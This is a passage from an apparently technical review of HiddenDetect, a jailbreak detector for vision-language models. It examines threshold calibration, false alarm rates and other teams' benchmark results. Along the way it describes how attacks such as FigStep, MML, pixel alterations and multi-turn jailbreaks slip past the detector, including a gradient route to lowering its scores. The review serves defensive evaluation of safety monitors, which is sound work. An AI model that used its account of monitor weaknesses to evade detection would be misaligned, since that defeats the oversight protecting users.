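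F1 also depends on the proportion of harmless inputs in the calibration data. If there were 50 harmless inputs with the same distribution of scores, the F1 at a threshold of 0.42 would drop to 0.29, and the highest F1 would be 0.40, at a threshold of 0.85. Balanced accuracy would still be highest at 0.42.

Hua and colleagues' best detector for LLaVA-1.6 had an AUROC of 0.986, but with a threshold chosen this way it still flagged about 15% of harmless test inputs. Some of these errors probably arose because most test inputs came from different datasets than the calibration inputs. For real services, Hua and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on a validation set to keep the FPR below a strict limit, such as 1%.

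### A fixed operating point on XSTest

Hu and colleagues set SALO's threshold on XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts often contain alarming words. They chose the score at which SALO flags 10% of the safe prompts and kept this threshold for every attack. This makes the comparison between detectors fair, since they all have the same false alarm rate.

Hu and colleagues expect the FPR on ordinary requests to be negligible because these requests are less ambiguous than XSTest. This is plausible, but it also means that the threshold may be higher than a given service needs, and the detector would then miss attacks that a lower threshold would catch. They note that a single operating point does not replace testing a range of thresholds on a service's own traffic. XSTest also contains only text, so it doesn't measure how a VLM detector scores harmless images.

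### How many harmless inputs are enough

MM-Vet, the source of harmless pictures in Jiang and colleagues' tests, has 218 samples. Suppose a detector flags none of them. If its true FPR is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{218}$, assuming the inputs are independent. This chance is 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/218} \approx 0.0137.$$

Even with no false alarms on 218 harmless inputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false positive rate (FPR) is about 1.4%. At 100,000 harmless requests a day, that rate would produce about 1,400 false alarms. A single false alarm among the 218 would raise the limit to about 2.2%.

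By the same calculation, an operator needs 299 harmless inputs with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. HiddenDetect uses six safe prompts to choose its layers. Even if those prompts had played no part in the choice, zero false alarms on them would only show that the FPR is below 39%.

There is similar uncertainty when the operator sets the threshold by counting down from the highest score. Using the 11th-highest of 1,000 scores as the threshold targets an FPR of 1%, but in 95% of such calibrations the true FPR will be between about 0.55% and 1.8%. For a 10% target on XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the range is about 7% to 14%.

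All these figures rely on the calibration inputs being a random sample of future requests. A thousand screenshots from one user contain much less information than a thousand requests from different people, and a larger sample doesn't correct for a kind of request that it leaves out.

### Why a high AUROC can hide a poor operating point

AUROC is the true positive rate averaged over all false positive rates (FPRs), but an operator who can tolerate an FPR of 1% uses only the first hundredth of that range. Two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different true positive rates there.

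Suppose the scores of attacks and harmless inputs are both normally distributed and the AUROC is 0.95. If both groups have the same spread, a threshold with an FPR of 1% catches 50% of attacks. At the same FPR, it catches 75% if the attack scores are spread twice as widely as the harmless ones, and about 17% if the harmless scores are spread twice as widely. The last case is a realistic concern for a refusal-word detector, because harmless requests range from birthday cakes to questions about poisons.

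Llorente-Saguer measured both quantities for text-only detectors. The first three rows of the table show averages over 12 small models for detectors that use directions fitted to hidden states. The other rows show safety classifiers tested on the same prompts. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard on the harm signal, ShieldGemma is a nine-billion-parameter Google model, and WildGuard is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B.

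| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Direction optimised for AUROC | 0.982 | 80% |
| Difference-in-means direction | 0.975 | 71% |
| Angle from a fitted direction | 0.962 | 61% |
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 58% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30% |

The first two rows differ by only 0.007 in AUROC but by nine percentage points in TPR. ShieldGemma misses about 70% of harmful prompts at this threshold despite its respectable AUROC. Hua and colleagues argue that an AUROC near 0.99 means the TPR stays high under a strict threshold. Judging from the table, that is likely at 0.99 but much less certain a few hundredths lower.

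The TPR at 1% FPR is also harder to measure than the AUROC. Llorente-Saguer's test set has 750 harmless prompts, so seven or eight of them determine the 1% point. A different sample could change the threshold and therefore the TPR. Best practice is to report both metrics, along with the number and kind of harmless inputs tested.

### Separate thresholds for text and images

Jiang and colleagues found that the refusal signal is weaker and appears later for jailbreaks that include generated pictures. If harmless requests with pictures also score lower than harmless text-only requests, a single threshold will not suit either kind of request.

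For example, suppose 1% of harmless text prompts score above 0.20 and 1% of harmless picture requests score above 0.12. Scores for attacks that use pictures average 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.03. If these attack scores are normally distributed, the text threshold of 0.20 catches about 9% of the attacks, and the picture threshold of 0.12 catches about 91%. Each threshold has an FPR of 1% on the type of input used to set it.

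Another detector, JailGuard, runs altered copies of a request through the model and measures how much the answers differ. Its default threshold is 0.025 for images and 0.02 for text, according to Hua and colleagues.

The software can easily apply separate thresholds to requests with and without pictures, but each threshold needs its own calibration set. An attacker can also choose which threshold applies by adding an irrelevant picture to a harmful text prompt. The tests should therefore include harmful text with blank or unrelated pictures, and the harmless set should include ordinary questions with irrelevant pictures.

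### When to recalibrate

A threshold applies only to the combination of model, chat template, system prompt, token list and layer band it was set for. Hidden states can change enough between versions of a model to affect detection. For example, Llorente-Saguer found that a direction from the base version of Gemma-3 worked poorly on the instruction-tuned version.

The chat template also affects detection. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions at the last prompt position in four chat models, with and without each model's chat template. Adding the template raised the average AUROC only from 0.972 to 0.993, but it raised the TPR at 1% FPR from 69% to 91%. It also moved the best layer by one to five layers in all four models. After a template change, the operator should therefore choose the band again and then reset the threshold.

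Changing the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions at the start of every conversation, can have a similar effect because the state at the last position depends on everything before it. For example, an instruction to refuse dangerous requests might raise the scores of harmless questions about medicine. The calibration prompts should therefore include the system prompt the service uses.

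A practical routine is to keep the calibration inputs and a set of known attacks, and rerun both after every change. If the old threshold flagged ten of 1,000 harmless inputs and now flags 40, users can expect four times as many false alarms. If it now flags none, the scores have probably fallen, and the detector may be missing attacks.

The threshold can also go out of date without any software change if users start sending different kinds of requests. *Revisiting JBShield* recommends periodic recalibration for this reason. This requires new harmless inputs, because rerunning the old ones on the same model returns the same scores.

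## Accuracy reported by the detector's authors

Jiang and colleagues tested HiddenDetect on three VLMs (LLaVA-1.6-7B, CogVLM-chat-v1.1 and Qwen-VL-Chat) and compared it with eight other detectors. HiddenDetect had the highest AUROC in every comparison in their main table. This is good evidence that refusal words carry a usable signal in these models. The size of its lead is less certain because several of the other detectors' scores are hard to explain.

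### The test sets

Two of the four test sets contain only text, and the other two contain attacks with pictures. Jiang and colleagues give some of the details below only in their code documentation.

| Test set | Attacks | Harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 200 unsafe text prompts | 250 safe text prompts of ten types |
| FigTxt | 350 FigStep requests as plain text, from seven safety scenarios | 300 text questions that the team wrote |
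| FigImg | FigStep requests from ten scenarios, printed in pictures | MM-Vet |
| MM-SafetyBench | Requests from eight scenarios, with printed words, generated pictures or both | MM-Vet |

The harmless inputs differ in how closely they resemble the attacks. Many of XSTest's safe prompts contain alarming words. In FigTxt, 150 of the harmless questions are direct, and the other 150 ask for steps in the style of FigStep. MM-Vet tests general skills such as recognising objects and reading text.

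The image sets differ in size, so Jiang and colleagues drew random samples to make the numbers of attacks and harmless inputs roughly equal. The ratio of attacks to harmless inputs has no systematic effect on AUROC, but AUROC varies slightly between samples, and they report only one value per test.

The documentation also lists two attack sets that are missing from the main tables of both the last preprint version (June 2025) and the conference paper. One has 300 samples from JailbreakV-28K, a collection of jailbreaks for VLMs. The other combines each request in a list of harmful requests with four pictures whose pixels an attacker has altered. The second omission is important because Jiang and colleagues name altered pixels as one of the two main ways to attack a VLM through its pictures, and their main results don't show whether HiddenDetect can catch such attacks.

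### The detectors used for comparison

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, computed it with GPT-2 and gave it, with the prompt's length, to a small trained classifier. They designed the method for attacks that add gibberish to a request. It caught 355 of 359 such attacks in their test but missed all 23 jailbreaks written by people. The attacks in XSTest and FigStep read like ordinary English, so perplexity was unlikely to do well on them.

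The strongest competitor was *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which computes how a model's weights would have to change to make it answer a prompt with "Sure". For some groups of weights, these changes (the gradients) are similar across harmful prompts but different for harmless ones. Two harmful and two harmless examples are enough to find these groups. A new prompt's score is the average cosine similarity between its gradients and those of the harmful examples. Like HiddenDetect, GradSafe needs only a few examples and a threshold, but it also requires a backward pass through the model for each request.

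*Gradient Cuff* (2024) uses a refusal loss, which reflects how readily a model refuses a prompt. It first checks the loss, then how steeply the loss changes when the prompt changes slightly.

The table describes all the detectors and gives their AUROC averaged over the four test sets.

| Detector | How it works | LLaVA-1.6 | CogVLM | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Adds up refusal scores over a layer band | 0.922 | 0.903 | 0.826 |
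| GradSafe | Compares gradients with those of harmful examples | 0.798 | 0.776 | 0.721 |
| Gradient Cuff | Checks the refusal loss and its steepness | 0.791 | 0.769 | 0.716 |
| MirrorCheck | Generates a new picture from the model's description of the original and compares the two | 0.762 | 0.737 | 0.687 |
| JailGuard | Compares the answers to altered copies of the request | 0.755 | 0.738 | 0.684 |
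| GPT-4V | Asks GPT-4V for a verdict | 0.752 | 0.727 | 0.674 |
| CIDER | Removes noise from the picture and checks how its match with the text changes | 0.750 | 0.730 | 0.677 |
| Self-detection | Asks the VLM itself for a verdict | 0.734 | 0.709 | 0.654 |
| Perplexity | Measures how improbable the text looks | 0.719 | 0.692 | 0.638 |

MirrorCheck and CIDER look for altered pixels, but FigImg uses printed words without such alterations. The set of altered pictures listed in the documentation would have suited them better. None of the eight methods compared is a classifier trained on the VLM's hidden states. Hua and colleagues made that comparison later.

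### Results by test set

| Model | Detector | XSTest | FigTxt | MM-SafetyBench | FigImg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | HiddenDetect | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | GradSafe | 0.714 | 0.831 | 0.889 | 0.760 |
| CogVLM | HiddenDetect | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 |
| CogVLM | GradSafe | 0.678 | 0.809 | 0.872 | 0.744 |
| Qwen-VL | HiddenDetect | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 |
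| Qwen-VL | GradSafe | 0.617 | 0.762 | 0.812 | 0.692 |

HiddenDetect averages 0.922 on LLaVA-1.6, with near-perfect separation of attacks from harmless questions on MM-SafetyBench and much weaker results on XSTest and FigImg. On FigImg, a randomly chosen harmless question scores higher than a randomly chosen attack about 15% of the time. HiddenDetect's lead over GradSafe is also smallest on FigImg in all three models, at 0.07 to 0.09.

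The detector's lead over GradSafe on XSTest is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Its AUROC of 0.868 has a 95% interval of about 0.83 to 0.90 by the standard formula for sampling error, far above GradSafe's 0.714.

Since LLaVA-1.6 and CogVLM share a language model, Qwen-VL is the only test of whether the method carries over to a different one. HiddenDetect's average is almost 0.10 lower on Qwen-VL than on LLaVA-1.6. The refusal tokens may suit Qwen-VL less well, but all the other detectors also did worse on it, so the cause may have little to do with HiddenDetect.

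### What these scores would mean in use

Jiang and colleagues report only AUROC, so an operator has to estimate the TPR at a strict threshold. The table gives estimates for HiddenDetect on LLaVA-1.6, assuming that the scores of attacks and harmless inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| Test set | AUROC | Approximate TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.997 | 94% |
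| FigTxt | 0.976 | 68% |
| XSTest | 0.868 | 23% |
| FigImg | 0.846 | 19% |

The real figures could be considerably higher or lower, depending on the shape of the score distributions, and an operator would have to run the code and look at the scores to find them. But the conversion shows that a detector with an average AUROC of 0.92 could still miss about four out of five printed-text attacks at a strict threshold.

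### Printed requests against ordinary pictures

Both picture sets take their harmless inputs from MM-Vet, whose questions differ from the attacks in more than harmfulness. Every FigImg attack shows printed words and comes with the same typed message, which asks the model to fill in an empty numbered list. A program that searched for this message would reach an AUROC of 1 on FigImg without assessing harm. HiddenDetect scores 0.846, so it doesn't fully exploit this difference, but some of its success could still come from the style of the attacks.

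The choice of layers adds to this concern because the example prompts share formats with both picture sets. They include FigStep's empty list and two pictures with a crime named at the bottom, like the MM-SafetyBench pictures that combine a generated image with printed words.

FigTxt is a better test of whether style explains the results, because half of its harmless questions copy the format of the attacks. The AUROC over a mixed set of harmless inputs is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by their sizes:

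$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}A_{\text{direct}} + \tfrac{1}{2}A_{\text{step-by-step}}.$$

On LLaVA-1.6, $A$ is 0.976. Since $A_{\text{direct}}$ can't exceed 1, the AUROC against the step-by-step questions is at least $2 \times 0.976 - 1 = 0.952$. The detector can therefore distinguish a harmful FigStep request from a harmless one in the same format, at least in plain text. On Qwen-VL, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 0.732.

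FigImg has no such control. A suitable one would be pictures of harmless lists, such as steps for repairing a bicycle, with the usual typed message. If these made up half of the harmless inputs and HiddenDetect's AUROC against them were 0.60, its overall AUROC on FigImg would fall from 0.846 to about 0.72.

### Doubts about the competing scores

On XSTest, Jiang and colleagues report AUROCs for GPT-4V of 0.649 when the protected model is LLaVA-1.6, 0.623 for CogVLM and 0.567 for Qwen-VL. The 450 prompts are the same for all three models, and GPT-4V's judgment of a request shouldn't depend on which VLM is being protected. The AUROC for perplexity also varies, from 0.610 to 0.525, although Jiang and colleagues used each method's default settings and Alon and Kamfonas computed perplexity with GPT-2. GPT-4V may have judged the VLM's replies as well as the requests, and perplexity may have been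 computed with each VLM's own language model, but Jiang and colleagues don't describe either arrangement.

GPT-4V's scores also look low. Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4, a text version of the same generation, whether each XSTest prompt was safe. It caught 97% of the unsafe prompts with a precision of 0.878, meaning that 87.8% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. That corresponds to 194 correct alarms and about 27 false ones, an FPR of about 11%. For a detector that only answers yes or no, the AUROC equals the balanced accuracy:

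$$\frac{0.97 + (1 - 0.108)}{2} \approx 0.93.$$

This is far above the 0.649 that Jiang and colleagues report for GPT-4V, and above HiddenDetect's 0.868. A different prompt or model version could account for part of the gap. Even so, asking a strong model may well work better on XSTest than reading LLaVA-1.6's refusal scores, although it requires an extra call for every request.

GradSafe's AUROC can be checked in a similar way against Xie and colleagues' results on Llama-2-7B-chat. At their threshold, GradSafe flagged 95% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and about 32 of the 250 safe ones, an FPR of 12.8%. At any higher FPR it must catch at least 95% of unsafe prompts, so its AUROC is at least $0.95 \times 0.872 \approx 0.83$. Jiang and colleagues report 0.714 on LLaVA-1.6. The drop may be real, since Llama-2-chat had more safety training than Vicuna, but if so, GradSafe might compete much better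 with HiddenDetect on a model that refuses more reliably.

Jiang and colleagues don't explain how they tested MirrorCheck and CIDER on XSTest and FigTxt, which contain no images, although both methods need one. They report AUROCs of 0.792 for MirrorCheck and 0.786 for CIDER on FigTxt with LLaVA-1.6. If they added a blank image to every prompt, the image itself would carry no information about harm.

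On all three models, each of the seven competitors in the main table scores highest on MM-SafetyBench, followed by FigTxt, FigImg and XSTest. This shared order is surprising because the methods examine such different things. The code's documentation includes instructions for rerunning HiddenDetect but not the competitors, so HiddenDetect's scores are easier to check than its margin over them.

### Inconsistencies in the paper

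Jiang and colleagues give three averages for Gradient Cuff in the text but leave it out of the main table, so there are no scores for individual test sets. The omission makes little difference to the ranking, because GradSafe's average is slightly higher on every model.

The AUROC for FigTxt on LLaVA-1.6 is 0.976 in the main table but 0.925 for the same band of layers in the experiment on the choice of layers. That experiment used a plain sum of the layer scores and replaced the 300 harmless text questions with MM-Vet. The picture sets, whose harmless inputs came from MM-Vet both times, scored at most 0.020 lower with the plain sum, so the change in harmless inputs probably explains most of the 0.051 gap on FigTxt.

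If so, some ordinary picture questions have higher band scores than the harmless text questions. Pictures may then raise the scores of harmless requests even though they weaken the refusal signal in attacks, which is another reason to set separate thresholds for text and images.

Jiang and colleagues also name different metrics for the layer experiment, AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) in the last version of the preprint and AUROC in the conference paper. The two can differ a great deal for the same detector, because AUPRC depends on the proportion of attacks in the test set. AUROC is probably correct, since it is the label in the later publication and the metric in the main results.

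They also justify using AUROC as consistent with earlier studies, citing both Alon and Kamfonas and Xie and colleagues. But Alon and Kamfonas used F2, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to catching attacks, and Xie and colleagues used mainly AUPRC. AUROC is still a reasonable choice, but it prevents direct comparison with either method's published scores.

The statement that LLaVA-1.6's hidden states for harmless questions are closer to refusal at layers 22 to 24 appears to be an error, and it also conflicts with the main results. If harmless questions scored higher across the band, the detector's AUROC on FigImg would be below 0.5 instead of 0.846.

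### Limitations the authors state

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes harmful prompts reliably produce distinct patterns in the hidden states. They say some attacks may evade it and suggest that future versions could adjust the threshold automatically.

Adjusting the threshold would not help against an attack that scores as low as a harmless request. An attacker with access to the model's weights could try to create one, because the band score changes smoothly with an image's pixels. Gradient methods that make a harmful answer more likely could therefore also lower the score. Jiang and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows how the detector works.

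The other limitation they list is that HiddenDetect doesn't correct the model's answers, and they propose combining it with a method that steers the reply. This is a smaller problem in practice if false alarms are rare enough for an operator to act on the flags. They don't discuss false alarms as a limitation.

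## Tests by other teams and comparison with trained detectors

Four other teams have used HiddenDetect as a baseline for their own detectors. It scored close to the figures that Jiang and colleagues report in some tests and far below them in others. Each team had more reason to tune its own detector than to tune HiddenDetect, so the results may understate how well HiddenDetect performs when carefully configured.

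### AUROC on pictures and on mixed inputs

Hua and colleagues tested HiddenDetect on LLaVA-1.6-7B, the same model that Jiang and colleagues used. Their first test follows the setup used for JailDAM, an earlier detector that learns what harmless inputs look like and flags anything that differs. They set aside 80% of MM-Vet v2, a set of harmless picture questions, for detectors that need harmless examples, and compared the remaining 20%, about 100 inputs, with three sets of attacks. The table gives the AUROC.

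| Detector | All attacks | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailbreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 0.805 | 0.827 | 0.577 | 0.833 |
| GradSafe | 0.851 | 0.851 | 0.680 | 0.908 |
| JailDAM | 0.955 | 0.913 | 0.961 | 0.947 |
| Distance from harmless examples | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.997 |

The last row measures the Mahalanobis distance of LLaVA's layer 16 hidden state from the harmless examples. This method is fitted without any attacks, yet it does far better than HiddenDetect, so the hidden states hold much more information than HiddenDetect extracts with its refusal words. But the test is easy, because Hua and colleagues plotted the hidden states and found that the attacks and the MM-Vet questions form clearly separate clusters, so a detector can tell them apart by style without recognising harm.

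HiddenDetect's AUROC of 0.577 on FigStep is barely better than chance. Jiang and colleagues report 0.846 for the same model and kind of attack, with harmless inputs from the original MM-Vet. Sampling error with about 100 harmless inputs is only 0.03 to 0.04, too small to explain the gap. The setup might explain it, since a different chat template or token list could lower the scores. Hua and colleagues describe in detail how they configured JailDAM, GradSafe and JailGuard, but for HiddenDetect they give only the layer bands.

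Their second test is a mixed benchmark of text and pictures. The 1,000 harmless inputs are 250 safe XSTest prompts, 300 FigTxt questions and 450 photo questions from the VizWiz dataset. The 900 attacks are 200 unsafe XSTest prompts, 350 FigTxt requests, 200 requests with altered pictures and 150 FigStep pictures.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 0.901 | 0.799 | 0.759 |
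| GradSafe | 0.754 | 0.720 | 0.802 |
| JailGuard | 0.778 | 0.440 | 0.762 |
| Best detector by Hua and colleagues | 0.986 | 0.981 | 0.962 |

The LLaVA result agrees with the original paper by Jiang and colleagues, which reports AUROCs of 0.868 on XSTest and 0.976 on FigTxt. Those two sets supply 1,100 of the 1,900 inputs. HiddenDetect's AUROC drops by 0.10 to 0.14 on the other two models.

### Catching attacks at a fixed false alarm rate

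Gan and colleagues measured the share of attacks each detector catches when it flags at most 5% of harmless MM-Vet questions. They used attacks from FigStep, JailBreakV (a mixed collection) and JAMLLM (which alters the image's pixels), keeping only those that had succeeded against the model under test. HiddenDetect caught a low share of the attacks from most of these sources.

| Model | JailBreakV | FigStep | JAMLLM |
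|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.335 | 0.552 | 0.340 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.415 | 0.624 | 0.611 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.545 | not tested | 0.363 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.775 | not tested | 0.653 |

They left out FigStep for the last two models because it succeeded in only 1% and 4% of attempts.

These numbers can't be compared directly with an AUROC of 0.92 because the metrics are different. If attacks and harmless inputs have normally distributed scores with the same spread, the three LLaVA-1.5 results correspond to AUROCs of about 0.81, 0.90 and 0.81. By the same conversion, Jiang and colleagues' AUROC of 0.846 on FigStep pictures implies a TPR of about 42% at a 5% FPR, below the 55% that Gan and colleagues measured. The 0.833 that Hua and colleagues found on JailbreakV-28K implies about 39%, close to the 34% here. Much of the apparent drop therefore comes from measuring at a fixed threshold, which is also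 how an operator would use the detector.

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), of the software company Intuit, ran a still stricter test in *SALLIE*. They set HiddenDetect's threshold on validation data so that it flagged at most 0.1% of harmless inputs. At that threshold, HiddenDetect caught 83% of text jailbreaks from the StrongREJECT benchmark but none of the FigStep pictures. Its F1 was 0.65 on text and 0.11 on pictures. Jiang and colleagues' own AUROC of 0.846 also suggests that HiddenDetect would catch only about 5% of attacks at so strict a threshold.

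HiddenDetect also missed 70% of prompt injections in text and 91% of those in pictures. These misses are less relevant because an injected instruction often asks for something the model would normally do, such as opening a web page, so there is little reason to expect it to evoke refusal words.

### Five attacks on three models

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested HiddenDetect on five attacks that use images. Two of the researchers work at Alibaba, as do some of HiddenDetect's developers, but the team was promoting its own method, LoD. The table gives HiddenDetect's AUROC.

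| Attack | Method | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MML | Disguises harmful text in the picture and asks the model to decode it | 0.453 | 0.337 | 0.913 |
| JOOD | Makes the input unlike anything in safety training | 0.958 | 0.851 | 0.886 |
| HADES | Pairs the request with a harmful picture | 0.998 | 0.915 | 0.964 |
| VAJM | Alters pixels | 0.993 | 0.744 | 0.977 |
| UMK | Alters pixels and adds optimised text | 0.931 | 0.533 | 0.968 |
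| Average | | 0.867 | 0.676 | 0.941 |

HiddenDetect is good at detecting attacks against LLaVA and CogVLM that alter image pixels. This evidence partly fills a gap in the original paper, whose main results include no such attack. But Gan and colleagues found that HiddenDetect caught only 34% of JAMLLM attacks on LLaVA-1.5, so success against one pixel attack doesn't guarantee success against another.

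MML is the clearest failure. Its AUROCs of 0.453 and 0.337 mean that the attacks tend to score lower than harmless inputs, so no threshold helps. A plausible reason is that the user's message describes a decoding puzzle and never contains the harmful words in plain form. That can't be the whole explanation, because HiddenDetect reaches 0.913 on the same attack in CogVLM.

The average is much lower on Qwen2.5-VL than on LLaVA and CogVLM, which both use Vicuna as their language model. Scores also fell outside the Vicuna family in tests by Hua and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues. The refusal tokens may suit Vicuna best. If so, a token list drawn from Qwen2.5-VL itself could recover some of the loss. In tests by Gan and colleagues, however, HiddenDetect did better on Janus-Pro than on the Vicuna-based LLaVA-1.5.

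### HiddenDetect against GradSafe

Jiang and colleagues found that HiddenDetect beat GradSafe, their strongest competitor, on every model and test set. Other teams' results are mixed. The table gives AUROCs, except in the last two rows, which give the average TPR at a 5% FPR across three attacks.

| Test | Model | HiddenDetect | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, four sets | LLaVA-1.6 | 0.922 | 0.798 |
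| Hua and colleagues, picture questions as the harmless set | LLaVA-1.6 | 0.805 | 0.851 |
| Hua and colleagues, mixed | LLaVA-1.6 | 0.901 | 0.754 |
| Hua and colleagues, mixed | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.799 | 0.720 |
| Hua and colleagues, mixed | InternVL3 | 0.759 | 0.802 |
| Liang and colleagues, five attacks | LLaVA | 0.867 | 0.730 |
| Liang and colleagues, five attacks | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.676 | 0.953 |
| Liang and colleagues, five attacks | CogVLM | 0.941 | 0.755 |
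| Gan and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Gan and colleagues | Janus-Pro | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The choice of test inputs can reverse the ranking even on the same model. On Qwen2.5-VL, HiddenDetect is ahead on the mixed benchmark, where more than half the inputs are text, and far behind on the five picture attacks.

A single attack can also greatly change a detector's average. On LLaVA, GradSafe's AUROC on UMK is only 0.056, so it scores almost every attack as safer than almost every harmless input. On the other four attacks, GradSafe averages 0.90 and HiddenDetect 0.85. An operator choosing between the two should therefore compare them on the attacks the service is likely to face.

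### Why the scores fall

The attacks that Gan and colleagues kept had all succeeded, so the model had not refused any of them. This selects cases where signs of refusal should be weakest. The size of the effect has a limit, which depends on how often each attack succeeds. If a share $a$ of attacks succeeds and the detector catches a share $T_s$ of those, its TPR over all attacks is at most

$$T_{\text{all}} \le a\,T_s + (1-a),$$

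with equality if it catches every attack that the model refused.

| Model and attack | Success rate | TPR on successful attacks | Highest possible TPR on all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, JailBreakV | 0.795 | 0.335 | 0.47 |
| LLaVA-1.5, FigStep | 0.912 | 0.552 | 0.59 |
| LLaVA-1.5, JAMLLM | 0.904 | 0.340 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2-VL, JailBreakV | 0.451 | 0.545 | 0.79 |
| MiniGPT-4, JailBreakV | 0.411 | 0.775 | 0.91 |

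On LLaVA-1.5, the attacks nearly always work, so selection accounts for at most 4 to 14 percentage points. On Qwen2-VL and MiniGPT-4, it could account for much more. Leaving out attacks that the model already refuses is also reasonable, because they do little damage and including them would credit the detector for attacks the model would have refused anyway.

Gan and colleagues label a vague or evasive answer as a successful jailbreak if it contains no clear refusal, so some of the attacks counted as missed may have produced nothing harmful.

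A second explanation concerns the model's hidden states. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three VLMs harmless and openly harmful requests, each with a picture. They sorted the harmful requests by whether the model refused or complied, then compared the hidden states at the last prompt position. In LLaVA-1.5, the main axis of variation separated harmless from harmful requests, and the next separated refusals from jailbreaks. Linear classifiers told the three groups apart almost perfectly in the middle and late layers.

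This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' results on text models, since the VLM seems to encode a jailbreak as harmful without refusing it. A classifier trained on the full hidden state can use the harm axis, which a detector based on refusal words may largely miss.

Wei and colleagues also found that many jailbroken replies warn about risk or illegality before going on to help. They computed the direction from the average refused state to the average jailbroken one. Adding the picture moved jailbreaks further along it than refused requests, and hardly moved harmless ones. Subtracting the part of the shift along this direction while the models ran made them considerably safer without hurting their performance on ordinary tasks. The evidence is strongest when the typed message is openly harmful. It is weaker for FigStep, where the typed message is innocuous and the model has to read the harmful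 request from the picture.

The token position the detector reads may also matter. Hu and colleagues found traces of refusal at earlier positions in text-only models, and these traces often survive attacks on the last position. Gibberish added after a harmful request can't change the hidden states already computed for the request itself. Their detector, SALO, caught more than 85% of such suffix attacks, although its training data excluded them.

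This protection only partly carries over to VLMs. In LLaVA's usual format, the picture comes before the question, so altered pixels can change the hidden states of every word that follows. A VLM detector that reads earlier positions might catch more attacks that add text at the end, but an adversarial picture could still change the states it reads.

Differences between harmless sets probably explain little of the fall on picture attacks, since Hua and colleagues' first test, Gan and colleagues' test and the original paper all used versions of MM-Vet. The model version could matter more. Gan and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5 and report neither the layer band nor the token list they gave HiddenDetect. None of this explains the gap between 0.577 and 0.846 on FigStep, where the model and the metric were the same. Running the published code on Hua and colleagues' inputs would be the quickest way to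 find the cause.

### How the trained detectors work

These teams' detectors all use the same kind of internal state as HiddenDetect, but they are trained on examples. They differ mostly in the examples they need.

| Detector | Examples for fitting | What it fits |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 12 prompts and a token list | Nothing, but the prompts set the layer band |
| LoD | 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful inputs, then 320 harmless ones | A linear classifier per layer and a small network |
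| JDJN | A few hundred inputs, including successful jailbreaks | A mask over each layer's neurons and a linear classifier |
| Contrastive scoring | 1,000 harmless inputs and 1,000 attacks | A compression network and a model of each dataset |
| SALLIE | About 45,000 harmless inputs and 20,000 attacks | A reference set for each layer |

**Contrastive scoring.** This method, by Hua and colleagues, starts with the hidden state at the last position of one middle layer. A small network compresses its 4,096 numbers to 256. Training pulls inputs from the same dataset together, keeps different datasets apart, and pushes the centre of the harmless inputs away from the centre of the attacks. One version of the detector then scores the compressed vector $z$ as

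$$s(z) = \min_{d\,\in\,\text{harmless}} D_d(z) \;-\; \min_{d\,\in\,\text{attacks}} D_d(z),$$

where $D_d$ is the Mahalanobis distance from dataset $d$. A request at distance 6 from the nearest harmless dataset and 2 from the nearest attack dataset scores 4, which is suspicious. An unusual but harmless request at distances of 9 and 10 scores −1. A detector that knew only the harmless data would flag the second request first, because 9 is larger than 6. The other version replaces the two distances with those to the 50th-nearest harmless example and the 50th-nearest attack.

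Without the compression network, the first version's AUROC on LLaVA falls from 0.986 (averaged over 20 training runs) to 0.950, still well above HiddenDetect's. On InternVL3, removing the network lowers the AUROC more, from 0.950 to 0.810 at the layer tested.

The method failed on SafeMTData, a set of attacks that build up from innocent-looking requests over several turns of conversation. With no examples of such attacks, its accuracy on them was only 11.2% in one reported case. Adding 5 to 10 examples to the training data improved this greatly, and performance on the original datasets held up. Hua and colleagues explain the quick recovery with a formula for the number of examples needed, which is small if an attack varies in only a few directions. Their illustrative values give 44 examples times an unknown constant. They have to assume a constant of 0.1 to 0.3 to match the experiment, so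 the formula is compatible with the result but doesn't predict it.

Azov and colleagues retested the nearest-neighbour version on three small VLMs, using their own data and three training runs per model. Its average F1 over all attacks, including prompt injections, was 0.91 on Phi-3.5, 0.81 on Gemma-3 and 0.18 on SmolVLM2, and some results varied a lot between runs. Trained detectors can therefore also perform much worse when another team tests them.

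**JDJN.** To choose the neurons for their classifier, Gan and colleagues take jailbreaks that succeeded and learn a mask $m$ for each layer, with one value between 0 and 1 per neuron. A neuron here is a single number in the layer's output. The mask turns the layer's output $o$ into $(1-m)\odot o$, and training minimises

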